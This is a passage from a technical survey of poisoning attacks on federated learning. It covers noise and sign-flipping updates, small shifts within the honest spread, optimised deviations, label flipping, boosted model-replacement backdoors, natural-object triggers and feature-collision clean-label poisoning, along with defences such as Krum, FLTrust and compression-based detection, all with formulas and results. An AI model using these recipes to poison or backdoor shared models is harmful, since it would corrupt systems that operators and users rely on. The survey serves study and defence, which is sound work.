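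Wang and colleagues' theorem also implies that certifying a model against backdoors is at least as hard as certifying it against adversarial examples. In practice, researchers can certify only small alterations, and a certificate for a small trigger does not cover a large one. To rely on a certificate, the operator would also have to know how many clients are malicious and how much of their data is poisoned, and the server can observe neither.

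## Simulated untargeted attacks on image classifiers

Simulations measure how much damage particular attacks do, whereas the theorems often give only loose bounds. Researchers divide a public image collection among a few dozen simulated clients, have some (typically a fifth) send false updates, and record the shared model's clean accuracy. Most of the untargeted attacks they study are model poisoning, because false updates tend to do more general damage than corrupted training data does.

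### Random noise and reversed updates

The crudest attack sends random numbers in place of an update. The attacker aims only to disrupt and needs to know little beyond the usual size of an update. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, used a version of this attack as a weak baseline, drawing each parameter from a normal distribution fitted to the clients' models. With 20 of 100 clients sending this noise, a digit recogniser's error rate rose from 6% to 7% under the trimmed mean and fell from 11% to 10% under Krum.

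Noise of this size does little because it has no constant direction. Suppose $f$ of $n$ clients add independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to one parameter in each of $T$ rounds, the server takes a plain average, and nothing in the training pulls the parameter back. Compare this with the same clients adding $\sigma$ in the same direction every time:

$$\text{noise: } \frac{\sigma\sqrt{fT}}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{constant shift: } \frac{\sigma f T}{n}$$

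When 20 of 100 clients attack for 2,000 rounds, the noise moves the parameter by about $2\sigma$, while the constant shift moves it by $400\sigma$. Much larger noise would ruin a plain average, but robust aggregation rules are best at filtering out noise that large.

Sign flipping gives the attack a direction. The client estimates the honest update and sends its opposite, usually enlarged, to push the model towards higher loss. The client's own data are enough for a rough estimate. If a fraction $\alpha$ of clients send $-k$ times the honest average $\mu$, plain averaging gives

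$$(1 - \alpha - \alpha k)\,\mu$$

Training slows as $k$ grows. Once $k$ exceeds $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, which is 4 when a fifth of the clients are dishonest, each round makes the model worse, and the damage compounds because the next round starts from that worse model.

Shome and Eiers (2026), in *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*, ran this attack with 9 of 25 clients malicious and $k = 10$, so the plain average was about $-3\mu$. With plain averaging, accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, ended at 10%, the same as guessing. Accuracy was 48% with Krum but also 10% with the trimmed mean. The trimmed mean probably failed because honest values for a single parameter often vary by much more than their average. Even ten times the reversed average can then fall among the honest values, where trimming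 the extremes doesn't remove it.

### Small shifts within the honest spread

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack that exploits the natural variation among honest clients' updates. The dishonest clients all shift each parameter by the same modest amount, around one standard deviation of the honest values. They aim to keep training from converging without sending updates that look like outliers. When the data are IID, the attackers can estimate the average and spread from their own clients, so they don't need to see honest updates.

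If honest values are normally distributed, about one honest client in six has a value more than a standard deviation above the average, so the shifted value is not extreme. Krum is more vulnerable. With $d$ parameters of equal spread, an update shifted by one standard deviation is typically $\sigma\sqrt{2d}$ from an honest update, which is also the typical distance between two honest updates. Because the dishonest updates are identical, each has several neighbours at distance zero, and Krum gives them the best scores.

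Baruch and colleagues simulated 51 clients. They first made every client shift its parameters, to test how large a change the models could tolerate. A shift of half a standard deviation lowered accuracy from 96.1% to 89.0% on MNIST and from 59.6% to 28.4% on CIFAR-10. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, a fifth of the clients shifted their parameters by one standard deviation. The reported drops in accuracy were 28% for plain averaging, 45% for the trimmed mean, 52% for Bulyan (which combines Krum with trimming) and 66% for Krum. These must be relative drops, since accuracy without the attack was only 59.6%, and they correspond to accuracies of roughly 43%, 33%, 29% and 20%.

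Plain averaging did best because it diluted the shift to a fifth of its size, but it does not do best on every dataset. In Shome and Eiers's simulations of the same attack, averaging beat Krum on CIFAR-10 (52% to 24%) but lost to it on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures (55% to 89%).

The damage builds up over rounds, but only to a limit. As the model moves away from its optimum, the honest clients' gradients push it back harder, and it settles where they cancel the attack. Suppose the loss is quadratic with curvature $\mu$ and the attack biases the aggregate by $b$ in every round. At a distance $x$ from the optimum the honest gradient is $\mu x$, so the model settles at $x = b/\mu$, where the excess loss is $b^2/(2\mu)$. The best aggregation rules that consider each round separately still allow a bias of about $\sigma\sqrt{\delta}$ when a fraction $\delta$ of clients is dishonest,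 which leaves an excess loss of about $\delta\sigma^2/(2\mu)$.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved a lower bound of this order for every method that ignores which client sent what in earlier rounds, including Krum, the median and the trimmed mean. Their remedy is for each client to send its momentum, a running average of its gradients, instead of a single gradient. Averaging shrinks honest noise but not a constant shift. When each new gradient gets a weight of 0.1, a common setting, the noise falls to about 23% of its former size, so a client whose constant shift put it one standard deviation from the average is now more than four away.

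The remedy requires the same clients to take part repeatedly, and a phone that joins training once a month gives the server little history to average. Karimireddy and colleagues note that if the attacker can use different clients in each round, the lower bound applies to every method.

### Optimised deviation

Fang and colleagues treated the attack as an optimisation problem. In each round, the attacker looks for updates that the server will accept and that move the shared model as far as possible against the direction it would otherwise have taken. This requires some knowledge of the aggregation rule and the honest updates. They tested the attack with full knowledge of all clients' models, as an upper limit, and with partial knowledge, where the attacker sees only the clients it controls.

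In the main experiments, 20 of 100 clients were dishonest, the data were moderately non-IID, and every client took one training step per round. The table shows the error rates of a neural network on MNIST after 2,000 rounds, averaged over 50 runs.

| Rule | No attack | Random noise | Flipped labels | Optimised, partial knowledge | Optimised, full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11% | 10% | 10% | 75% | 77% |
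| Trimmed mean | 6% | 7% | 7% | 14% | 23% |
| Median | 6% | 6% | 16% | 28% | 32% |

Attacks with partial knowledge were nearly as effective against Krum as attacks with full knowledge. The experiments also covered logistic regression, a model simple enough for the convergence theorems to apply. With full knowledge, the attack raised its error under the trimmed mean from 12% to 52%. This doesn't contradict the theorems, which leave out constants and assume IID data, but it does show that their guarantees may offer little protection in practice.

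In *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021), Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tuned the size and direction of the deviation more carefully. They considered four attackers, one for each combination of knowing or not knowing the honest updates and the server's aggregation rule. One experiment used CIFAR-10 and the trimmed mean, with a fifth of the 50 clients dishonest. Accuracy was 67.7% without an attack. With full knowledge, the attack by Fang and colleagues lowered accuracy by 15.8 points, and Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's attack lowered it by 45.8. Their attack still lowered it by 38.7 points when the attacker knew neither the honest updates nor the rule.

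These figures depend heavily on the task and the set-up. On MNIST, the same fully informed attacker reduced accuracy by only 11.0 points under the trimmed mean and 4.4 under the median. When the server picked 10 of the 50 clients per round on CIFAR-10, the accuracy drop under the trimmed mean shrank from 45.8 to 14.0 points, because some rounds included few or no dishonest clients. An attack in one badly chosen direction even raised MNIST accuracy by 4.7 points under Krum.

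### Attacks from 2024 to 2026

Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) found in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* that the deviations in Fang and colleagues' earlier attack partly cancel over the rounds, although Fang and colleagues had expected them to add up. The attack recomputes its direction every round, so it may push a parameter up in one round and down in the next. On MNIST with the trimmed mean, about 10% of the parameters changed direction between rounds during roughly the first 1,000 rounds, and the model's error was high. The share later rose above 40%, close to the 50% expected if directions were random, and the model recovered.

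Xie and colleagues propose an attack that pushes the model in the same direction throughout training and needs no information about honest clients. They report that it broke eight defences on five datasets and often reduced the model's accuracy to that of random guessing. Shome and Eiers also tested it and got a more mixed result on CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell to 14% with median aggregation but was 57% with Krum.

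In earlier attacks, compromised clients usually coordinated their updates. *XFED* reports that compromised clients that did not communicate with each other still got past eight defences on six datasets and did more damage than six existing attacks.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Undermining Federated Learning Accuracy in EdgeIoT via Variational Graph Auto-Encoders*, applied the attack to small devices that train over a wireless link. The malicious devices eavesdrop on their neighbours' updates and craft similar-looking ones that raise the loss. With five honest and two malicious devices, accuracy fluctuated between 50% and 70% on CIFAR-10 and between 50% and 80% on Fashion-MNIST over 100 rounds. The simulated devices are IoT devices, but they train on ordinary photographs, so the experiment is little evidence about sensor classifiers. The server weighted the attacker's updates by the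 sample count the attacker reported. Encrypting the uploads would presumably prevent the attacker from reading the updates it needs.

### Traces left by compression

Clients often compress updates to save bandwidth. The detail that lossy compression discards depends on the update's structure, so Shome and Eiers use compression to examine updates. Their server unpacks and rescales each update, compresses it again and takes five measurements, including the reconstruction error, the change in the number of near-zero values and the compressed size. Clients cannot falsify these measurements directly because the server does the second compression.

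The server then looks for the tightest cluster that contains a majority of the clients. If $d$ is a client's distance from the cluster's centre, as a multiple of the cluster's radius, the client's trust weight is

$$a = \frac{1}{1 + (2d)^4}$$

A client halfway to the edge gets a weight of 0.5, and one at twice the radius gets 0.004. The server combines the original updates with a median that uses these weights.

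Shome and Eiers tried six attacks on CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and a set of shopping records, with 9 of 25 clients malicious. Their method had the highest accuracy in 7 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, and was within 1.7 points of the best in the rest. The measurement that contributed most to separating honest from malicious clients varied by attack. The change in near-zero values accounted for 68% of the separation for small shifts, and the squared reconstruction error accounted for 54% for reversed updates.

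The method assumes that honest clients resemble each other. In one test with increasingly non-IID data, the separation fell from 7.0 to 4.0 and the attackers' share of the total weight rose from 0.28% to 1.21%, still far below the 36% they would have had in a plain average. When the attacker adjusted the attack's strength to the defence, accuracy barely changed on CIFAR-10 but fell more on Fashion-MNIST. The extra compression raised the server's time per round on CIFAR-10 from 0.40 to 1.35 seconds. Shome and Eiers did not test backdoors, and a backdoor update may be much harder to detect because it can stay closer to an honest one.

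### Detection with a held-out test

All these attacks lower clean accuracy, so a test on labelled images that no client trained on will reveal a collapse. Smaller losses are harder to recognise. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of FEMNIST, on which an honest system reaches 85%. An operator whose poisoned model scores between 78% and 82% may never learn that 85% was possible. If the operator had a figure from before the attack, a drop of three points would probably stand out even with only 1,000 test images, since the standard error at 85% would be about 1.1 points.

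A low score can also occur without an attack. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi trained on an unbalanced version of MNIST in which one digit supplied half the data, the next a quarter, and so on. Even with no dishonest clients, models aggregated with Krum or the median learned only the two most common of the ten digits.

The score also doesn't identify the clients responsible, because it describes the combined model. Baruch and colleagues suggest blocking subsets of clients and observing the effect. But if 20 of 100 clients are dishonest, a random group of ten will include at least one of them about 90% of the time, and blocking only a few attackers at a time may change little.

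Fang and colleagues tried a more systematic version, in which the server combines the updates with and without each client's and rejects those that most increase the error or loss on a validation set. Rejecting updates by loss worked well against their attack on the trimmed mean but poorly against their attack on Krum. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr later found that such comparisons can fail badly when dishonest clients collude, because removing only one of them changes almost nothing.

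### Severity and rollback

*XFED* argues that untargeted attacks are more severe because they can cripple a model, as Shejwalkar and Houmansadr had argued earlier. Baruch and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, calling the prevention of convergence "not very interesting" because the attacker gains no later benefit and the server will notice and respond. Xie and colleagues likewise expect users to eventually abandon a ruined model, which makes the attack a denial of service.

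The claim that untargeted attacks are more severe depends on the damaged model staying in use or the operator having no replacement. Suppose a classifier handles 10,000 images a day. If an untargeted attack makes it misclassify half of them and the operator restores the previous version after one day, the attack causes 5,000 errors. A backdoor that the attacker uses ten times a day for two years causes 7,300, and the attacker chooses every one. If the operator takes two days to restore the old version, the untargeted attack causes more errors, though they may still do less harm.

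Shejwalkar and colleagues make a better case for severity with attacks that lower accuracy by only a few percentage points. Such an attack affects every user, may go unnoticed for a long time, and could benefit a competitor, but it does not cripple the model. The claim that untargeted attacks are devastating therefore mostly concerns stronger attacks than the claim that they are hard to notice.

Rollback also has limits. The training procedure in *A Little Is Enough* returns the version with the best test accuracy from any round, and *Manipulating the Byzantine* measures damage the same way, so their figures already account for rollback within a training run. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with the trimmed mean, the best version reached only about 22% test accuracy. If an attacker is present from the first round, there is no good version to return to, so the operator needs a model from before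 the attack.

Dishonest clients remain after an old model is restored, and they can attack again as soon as training resumes. If the server can identify them, it can rebuild an accurate model from the other clients, as Xie and colleagues note. Otherwise the operator has to keep using the old model without improving it. That may hardly matter for a digit recogniser, but a classifier whose inputs change, such as one that detects new kinds of network intrusion, will get worse the longer the attacker can block its training.

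## Simulated targeted attacks that change labels or plant triggers

Untargeted poisoning can ruin a model, which alerts the operator to the attack. Targeted attackers try to avoid detection by preserving accuracy on clean data, so the simulations report clean accuracy alongside attack success rate (ASR). Most of these attacks mislabel training samples, since nobody at the server can check them, as the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) notes.

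### Label flipping

In label flipping, malicious clients relabel every sample of one class (the source class) as another (the target class), then train normally. This is pure data poisoning, and the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model or tamper with the training software.

Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, simulated the attack on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST with IID data spread across 50 clients. Five clients were picked at random in each of 200 rounds. The table shows the average effect over ten runs when 10% of clients were malicious. The middle columns give the change in recall, the share of a class's test images that the model classifies correctly. Each class is a tenth of the test set, so the change in overall accuracy is a tenth of the sum of these changes.

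| Labels flipped | Source class | Target class | Other eight classes, summed | Implied change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane to bird | −6.28 points | +1.58 | +0.34 | −0.44 |
| Automobile to truck | −6.22 | +2.28 | +0.16 | −0.38 |
| Dog to cat | −6.12 | +3.00 | +0.17 | −0.30 |
| Trouser to dress | −2.23 | +0.25 | +0.01 | −0.20 |
| Coat to shirt | −9.96 | +2.40 | +0.09 | −0.75 |
| Shirt to T-shirt | −8.87 | +2.59 | +0.20 | −0.61 |

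An operator who looks only at overall accuracy could easily miss changes this small. The attack does much more damage with more malicious clients. When 40% of clients were malicious, the share of dogs the model recognised fell from 69% to zero, and overall accuracy fell from 78.3% to 74.4%. Losing the dogs alone should have lowered overall accuracy by 6.9 points, so gains in the other classes must have offset about three points. Most of that gain was probably in cats, because a model that never predicts "dog" cannot mistake a cat for one.

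Some attackers deliberately choose which pair of classes to flip. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (2023) describes the idea that flipping labels works better between classes with similar features. Tolpegin and colleagues found no clear evidence for this. Without poisoning, their CIFAR-10 model mistook 200 dogs for cats and only 16 airplanes for birds. Yet in most settings, relabelling airplanes as birds reduced recall for airplanes more than relabelling dogs as cats reduced recall for dogs. This may be partly because the model was already worse at recognising dogs, so dog recall had less room to fall.

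The effect of label flipping fades quickly once the flipping stops. When the malicious clients took part only in the first 75 rounds, the final model was about as good as an unpoisoned one. When they joined after round 75, the result depended heavily on which clients were picked for the final round. If at least one of those was malicious, source-class recall was on average 12 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 24 points lower on Fashion-MNIST than if none were. With five malicious clients among 50, a random pick of five includes at least one of them about 42% of the time. An operator could therefore probably undo most of the damage by finishing training with a few rounds that use only trusted clients.

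Tolpegin and colleagues also propose a way to find the malicious clients. The server takes only the parameters that feed the output for the suspected source class and reduces them to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation. The malicious updates formed a separate cluster even when only one client in 50 was malicious. This method would not work with secure aggregation, and the clusters may be less distinct with non-IID data, because the IID data in these experiments made the honest clients unusually alike.

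### Boosted updates and model replacement

Two attacks from 2018 rely on control of the update. Both address the problem that averaging dilutes a single client's update. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) simulated one malicious client among ten on Fashion-MNIST. The client aimed to make the model classify one particular picture of a sandal as a sneaker, without altering the picture.

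The malicious client first trains on the sandal with the wrong label, which gives an ordinary update $\delta$. If the client's weight in the average is $\alpha$, the shared model moves by only $\alpha\delta$. The client therefore multiplies its update by $1/\alpha$, here ten, before sending it:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \alpha \cdot \frac{\delta}{\alpha} + \sum_{k \neq m} \alpha_k \Delta_k = w_t + \delta + \sum_{k \neq m} \alpha_k \Delta_k$$

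Here $m$ is the malicious client and the sum is the honest clients' contribution. After three rounds the shared model classified the sandal as a sneaker with high confidence, and it still reached good accuracy on other images.

However, the boosted update was easy to detect. The attacker's model was always more than ten points below the shared model in accuracy on validation images, and the values in its update had a different distribution from those in honest updates. When Bhagoji and colleagues added penalties for both differences to the attacker's training objective, the update passed the accuracy check in 10 of 15 rounds. With a further refinement, it passed in almost all rounds. They also found that visual explanations, which highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a model's decision, looked nearly identical for the honest and poisoned models.

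Neither Krum nor the median stopped the attack. Krum selected the malicious update in 26 of 40 rounds. Under the median, the attacker did not need to boost its update, and the model gave the wrong answer with a confidence of about 0.9 in 11 of 14 rounds. The convergence proofs for these rules do not rule out such an attack, because misclassifying one sandal barely affects the average loss.

When Bhagoji and colleagues had the same client poison only its data, by adding 1,000 mislabelled copies of the sandal, the shared model still classified the picture correctly. In centralised training, about 50 poisoned samples can be enough. The researchers conclude that model poisoning is much more effective than data poisoning in federated learning. That is fair for a single client among ten, but the label-flipping results show that it doesn't extend to larger groups.

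Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, went further and replaced the whole model. Their attacker trains a model $X$ that does well on the ordinary task and also contains a backdoor, then sends the difference between $X$ and the current shared model, scaled up by $1/\alpha$:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \alpha \cdot \frac{X - w_t}{\alpha} + \sum_{k \neq m} \alpha_k \Delta_k = X + \sum_{k \neq m} \alpha_k \Delta_k$$

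When training has nearly converged, the honest updates are small and partly cancel each other out, so the new shared model is almost exactly $X$. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020) describes complete replacement as the ideal case for the attacker. Early in training, the honest updates add up to a large change that moves the model away from $X$. This is consistent with Bhagoji and colleagues' remark that replacement fails before the model has converged.

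Model replacement can plant a backdoor in a single round, but it requires a conspicuously large update. With ten equal clients, the update is ten times as long as $X - w_t$, the change the attacker wants. If the server clips the update to the length of $X - w_t$, only a tenth of that change reaches the global model. *XMAM* (2022) describes a less conspicuous alternative, in which a group of malicious clients plants the backdoor over several rounds without scaling up their updates.

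Bagdasaryan and colleagues wanted the backdoor to last for several rounds after the attack, but they counted an attack as successful if the backdoor worked well in at least one round. This criterion suits an attacker who needs the error only once. Later experiments usually report the ASR of the final model, which is a stricter test, so success rates under the two criteria are not comparable.

### Backdoors on rare inputs

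Bagdasaryan and colleagues mainly studied "semantic" backdoors, in which the trigger is a property that some natural images already have. In the *XMAM* version, the attacker labels green cars as birds, and the model then classifies any green car as a bird.

Semantic backdoors are weaker if honest clients also have pictures of green cars, because their training pulls the model back towards the right answer. Wang and colleagues avoid this with "edge-case" backdoors, which target inputs that look easy to classify but hardly ever occur in the training or test data. They planted such backdoors in models for image classification, character recognition, text prediction and sentiment analysis, although the attacker had to tune the attack carefully. The 2023 survey misleadingly describes the attack as flipping labels into rare classes. The attack relies on rare inputs, and the target class can be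 common.

Rare inputs suit the attacker because few honest clients can correct the error and a test set is unlikely to contain such inputs. Wang and colleagues also point out a fairness concern, since these inputs may come from an underrepresented group of users.

The table summarises what each attack needs.

| Attack | Intended error | What the attacker must control | Must the input be altered in use? |
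|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | One class taken for another | Local labels | No |
| Boosted update | A few chosen inputs misread | The update | No |
| Model replacement | Any backdoor | The update | Only for an artificial trigger |
| Rare-input backdoor | An unusual kind of input misread | Local samples and labels; control of the update helps | No |
| Pixel-pattern backdoor | Any input with the pattern misread | Local images and labels; control of the update helps | Yes |

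### Flipped circles and a pixel trigger

Perifanis and Pavlidis tested label flipping and a pixel-pattern backdoor on the same ten non-IID clients, which makes their experiment useful for comparing the two. Both attacks poison data without boosting. Their ten-class sketch recogniser was 97.5% accurate before federated training began. The clients then trained only its last layer, 12,810 of 970,762 parameters, for 50 rounds, while the rest of the network (the backbone) stayed frozen.

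For label flipping, malicious clients relabelled all their circles as donuts. For the backdoor, they added a small white pattern to the corner of 20% of their training images, all from the other nine classes, and labelled those images as donuts. The poisoned share in the table is a fraction of all clients' training circles for label flipping, and of all clients' training images for the backdoor.

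| Attack | Malicious clients | Poisoned share | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | None | 0% | 97.62% | 0.60% |
| | 10% | 2.2% | 97.64% | 0.60% |
| | 30% | 64.3% | 96.48% | 12.60% |
| | 50% | 21.4% | 97.68% | 0.60% |
| | All | 100% | 87.92% | 97.80% |
| Backdoor | None | 0% | 97.64% | 0.42% |
| | 10% | 2.0% | 97.64% | 0.73% |
| | 30% | 6.8% | 97.34% | 21.87% |
| | 50% | 10.0% | 97.10% | 31.27% |
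| | All | 20.0% | 96.84% | 54.71% |

Label flipping worked when 30% of clients were malicious but not when 50% were. Perifanis and Pavlidis drew the malicious clients separately for each run, and the three in the 30% run happened to hold 64.3% of the circles. The five in the 50% run held only 21.4%, so honestly labelled circles outnumbered the flipped ones, and the attack success rate stayed at the background rate of three images in 500. With non-IID data, the number of malicious clients can therefore be a poor predictor of the danger to a particular class.

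When every client was malicious, the model took 489 of the 500 test circles for donuts, compared with three before. That is 486 additional errors in a test set of 5,000:

$$(97.80\% - 0.60\%) \times 10\% = 9.72 \text{ points}$$

The observed loss was 9.70 points (97.62 − 87.92), or 485 images, so the misread circles account for essentially all of it. The same calculation for the 30% run gives a predicted loss of 1.20 points, close to the observed 1.14.

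The 30% runs also allow a fairly even comparison of the attacks, because the malicious clients were the same and poisoned similar numbers of samples (888 circles and 843 triggered images). The backdoor had a higher ASR than label flipping (21.9% against 12.6%) and reduced accuracy by less (0.30 points against 1.14). Honest clients have correctly labeled circles that contradict the flipped labels, but they have no images with the trigger pattern that would contradict the backdoor.

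With half the clients malicious, the backdoor lowered accuracy by 0.54 points, or 27 test images. Accuracy varied by only seven images across the rounds of an attack-free run, so an operator with a fixed test set might notice a slight decline. But that decline would hardly suggest a backdoor, and a different random seed might produce a change of similar size.

These results come from one run per setting, so small differences may be chance. The frozen backbone probably weakened the backdoor, because the attacker could use only features that the network already computed. The ASR was also still rising at round 50. The original model had been trained on 79.8% of the evaluation images. Runs can still be compared with each other, but the accuracies are weak evidence of performance on new drawings, and circles the model had already learned may be harder to flip.

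### The same attacks under FLTrust

Perifanis and Pavlidis repeated every run with FLTrust, which weights each update by how closely it agrees with an update the server computes on its own clean data. The server used 1,000 images kept from the original training.

| Attack | Malicious clients | ASR with FedAvg | ASR with FLTrust | Clean accuracy with FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 30% | 12.60% | 0.80% | 97.64% |
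| | 50% | 0.60% | 0.60% | 97.66% |
| | All | 97.80% | 97.80% | 88.02% |
| Backdoor | 30% | 21.87% | 1.76% | 97.52% |
| | 50% | 31.27% | 4.02% | 97.46% |
| | All | 54.71% | 50.20% | 96.48% |

FLTrust never excluded a client completely. In the backdoor run with half the clients malicious, it gave malicious clients an average trust score of 0.16, compared with 0.43 for honest clients, which reduced the malicious clients' share of the total weight from 50.1% to 26.6%. The ASR fell by a much larger factor, probably because FLTrust also rescales all updates to the same length. The ASR was still rising slowly, from 3.0% at round 40 to 4.0% at round 50, so a longer run might have ended with a higher ASR.

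When all clients were malicious, FLTrust had no honest client updates to weight more heavily. Most of each client's data was still clean, so the poisoned updates were mostly aligned with the server's update and received positive scores.

The test favours the defence because the server's images came from the same distribution as the evaluation set and the attackers did not adapt to FLTrust. *SecureDyn-FL* (2026) reports that FLTrust did much worse on network-intrusion data, where some clients had no examples of attacks. Under one form of label flipping, the ASR was 100% against FLTrust and 0.6% against the paper's own method. FLTrust's success on sketches therefore may not carry over to other data.

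### Generated images with the target label

In *PoiCGAN*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) studied factory and infrastructure inspection, where a targeted error could make a classifier mistake one defect for another. They used images of steel defects, power-line faults and material textures. Eight of 20 clients were malicious, the server picked ten clients per round, and the attack ran from round 50 to round 200.

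The attacker trains an image generator to produce pictures that resemble the source class and gives them the target label. The malicious clients train only on these pictures. The method changes both features and labels, but it is dirty-label poisoning because an inspector who knew the classes would reject the labels. Liu and colleagues note that if the generator trains for too long, its images look so much like real ones that the attack becomes ordinary label flipping. They did not scale up the updates in their main experiments, so the attack there was data poisoning.

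The reported average attack success rate was 83.97%, 15.6 to 30.8 points higher than for three earlier attacks. The abstract mistakenly presents 83.97% as the improvement over those attacks. Average accuracy was 85.13%, 8.87 points below the 94.0% for clean models.

These two averages are hard to reconcile. If the source class makes up a share $q$ of the test set, every successful attack on it is an error, and so

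$$\text{accuracy} \le 1 - q \cdot \text{ASR}$$

With six equal classes and an ASR of 83.97%, overall accuracy can be at most 86.0%. To reach 85.13%, the model could make other mistakes on only about 0.9% of the test set, although the clean models were wrong on 6%. If the other five classes had kept their clean accuracy of 94%, overall accuracy would have fallen by at least 13 points, and by 15.7 points if the model had misclassified the whole attacked class.

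Judging by their figures for power-line faults, Liu and colleagues probably left the source class out when they measured accuracy under attack, although they define accuracy over all test samples. The test set has 146 images, and the clean accuracy of 88.4% corresponds to 129 correct classifications. The accuracies in the tests with defences, 88.6%, 87.8% and 86.2%, don't match any whole number of images out of 146, but they do match whole numbers out of 123, which is the size of the test set without the 23 source-class images.

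With a defence called FLAME, which clusters and clips updates and adds noise, the attack had an ASR of 56.5%, or 13 of the 23 source-class images. The reported accuracy of 86.2%, which leaves out the source class, is only 2.2 points below the clean figure. With that class included, the model classified at most 116 of 146 images correctly (106 from the other classes and 10 from the source class). That is 79.5%, a loss of at least 8.9 points. If the main averages also leave out the source class, the attack lowered accuracy by 8.87 points on classes it was not meant to affect, and overall accuracy was at most about 74%.

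The attack does seem to withstand defences better than the earlier attacks. Its ASR was 56.5% with FLAME, 70% on steel defects with a method that adjusts the learning rate, and 75% on textures with Krum. The earlier attacks had ASRs of 8.7% to 55% in the same tests. However, Liu and colleagues tried each defence on only one dataset, and an ASR measured on 23 images has a standard error of about ten percentage points. On steel defects, accuracy under attack was 77.3%, compared with 94.4% for the clean model without a defence, and an operator who tested the model would probably notice the lower accuracy.

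### Natural objects as triggers

Some recent experiments replace the pixel pattern with an ordinary object that an attacker could wear or place in front of a camera. Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026), in *Beyond Corner Patches*, trained one classifier to recognise hair colour in portraits and another to recognise German traffic signs. Two of eight clients were malicious. Sunglasses were meant to trigger the label "black hair", and a small blue cap above a stop sign was meant to trigger the label of a different sign. An image-editing model added the objects to existing photographs.

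Herath and colleagues compared two kinds of attacker. The first trains normally on a mixture of clean and mislabelled triggered images, which is in effect data poisoning. They name this attack after Bagdasaryan, but they set the scaling factor to one, so it does not perform model replacement. The second attacker also changes the training objective, so that the network separates triggered from clean images internally while its parameters stay close to the shared model's. The table gives the ASR for one network on each task.

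| Aggregation | Sunglasses, ordinary training | Sunglasses, changed objective | Stop sign, ordinary training | Stop sign, changed objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 77.2% | 81.3% | 96.6% | 100.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 80.0% | 86.5% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| Multi-Krum | 52.1% | 84.5% | 63.4% | 98.4% |
| FLAME | 59.3% | 59.8% | 98.8% | 99.4% |
| FilterFL | 62.1% | 87.8% | 89.8% | 90.0% |

Data poisoning alone produced a strong backdoor under plain averaging (FedAvg). Controlling the training mattered most with Multi-Krum, where it raised the ASR by more than 30 points on both tasks but also reduced accuracy on hair colour. That accuracy was 79.5%, compared with 87.5% when only the six honest clients trained, a drop too large to be stealthy. Under FedAvg the corresponding drop was only 1.5 points.

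Herath and colleagues conclude that tests with corner patches underestimate the threat from natural triggers, but their tables do not show this directly because they include no corner patch for comparison. The tables also omit the background rate, the share of triggered images that an honest model would assign to the target class anyway. A hair-colour model that is wrong about 14% of the time may well have a background rate of several percent, although this could not explain the high ASRs on stop signs.

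*Color Matters* (2026) used black or white masks and sunglasses as triggers on a similar hair-colour task, keeping the type of object, its placement and the amount of poisoned data the same. Changing the colour alone changed the ASR significantly, even with robust aggregation. Herath and colleagues used black sunglasses to produce the answer "black hair", so their result may not hold for another colour or target class.

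Natural triggers are easier to defend against than pixel patterns in one respect, because they can occur in honest data. Clients may have correctly labelled photographs of people in sunglasses, and training on these would counteract the backdoor. An operator with such photographs could also measure accuracy on them separately and might find the error without knowing about the attack.

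## Clean-label experiments on image classifiers

Most targeted attacks give some training samples a wrong label, which anyone who looks at those samples can notice. In a clean-label attack, every poisoned photograph labelled "dog" does show a dog, but training on these photographs can still make a model give a wrong answer. Most research on these attacks concerns centralised training, where one party holds all the data. Far fewer experiments have tested them in federated learning.

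### Feature collision

A neural network's earlier layers turn an image's pixels into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer draws boundaries between the classes in feature space. Two images can look different to a person and still have almost the same features. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) used this to make a model misclassify one chosen image, the target.

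Suppose the target $t$ is a photograph of a fish, and the attacker wants the model to call it a dog. The attacker starts from an ordinary photograph of a dog, $b$, and searches for the poison image

$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x) - f(t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|^2$$

where $f$ gives an image's features. The first term draws the poison's features towards those of the fish. The second keeps its pixels close to the dog's, and $\beta$ sets the balance. An inspector sees a dog and accepts the label. To fit that label, though, the model has to shift its boundary so that a point among the fish counts as a dog, and the target sits at almost the same point, so it tends to cross over too.

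The attack succeeded on all 1,099 targets tested when the earlier layers stayed fixed. For each target, Shafahi and colleagues took a network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, and retrained only its last layer on 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish plus one poisoned image. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. The task suited the attacker because the last layer had more weights (2,048) than training images (1,801), so it could fit any labels.

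Some federated systems also keep the earlier layers fixed, as Perifanis and Pavlidis's sketch recogniser did. Feature collision might work well on such systems, but Perifanis and Pavlidis tested only poisoning with wrong labels.

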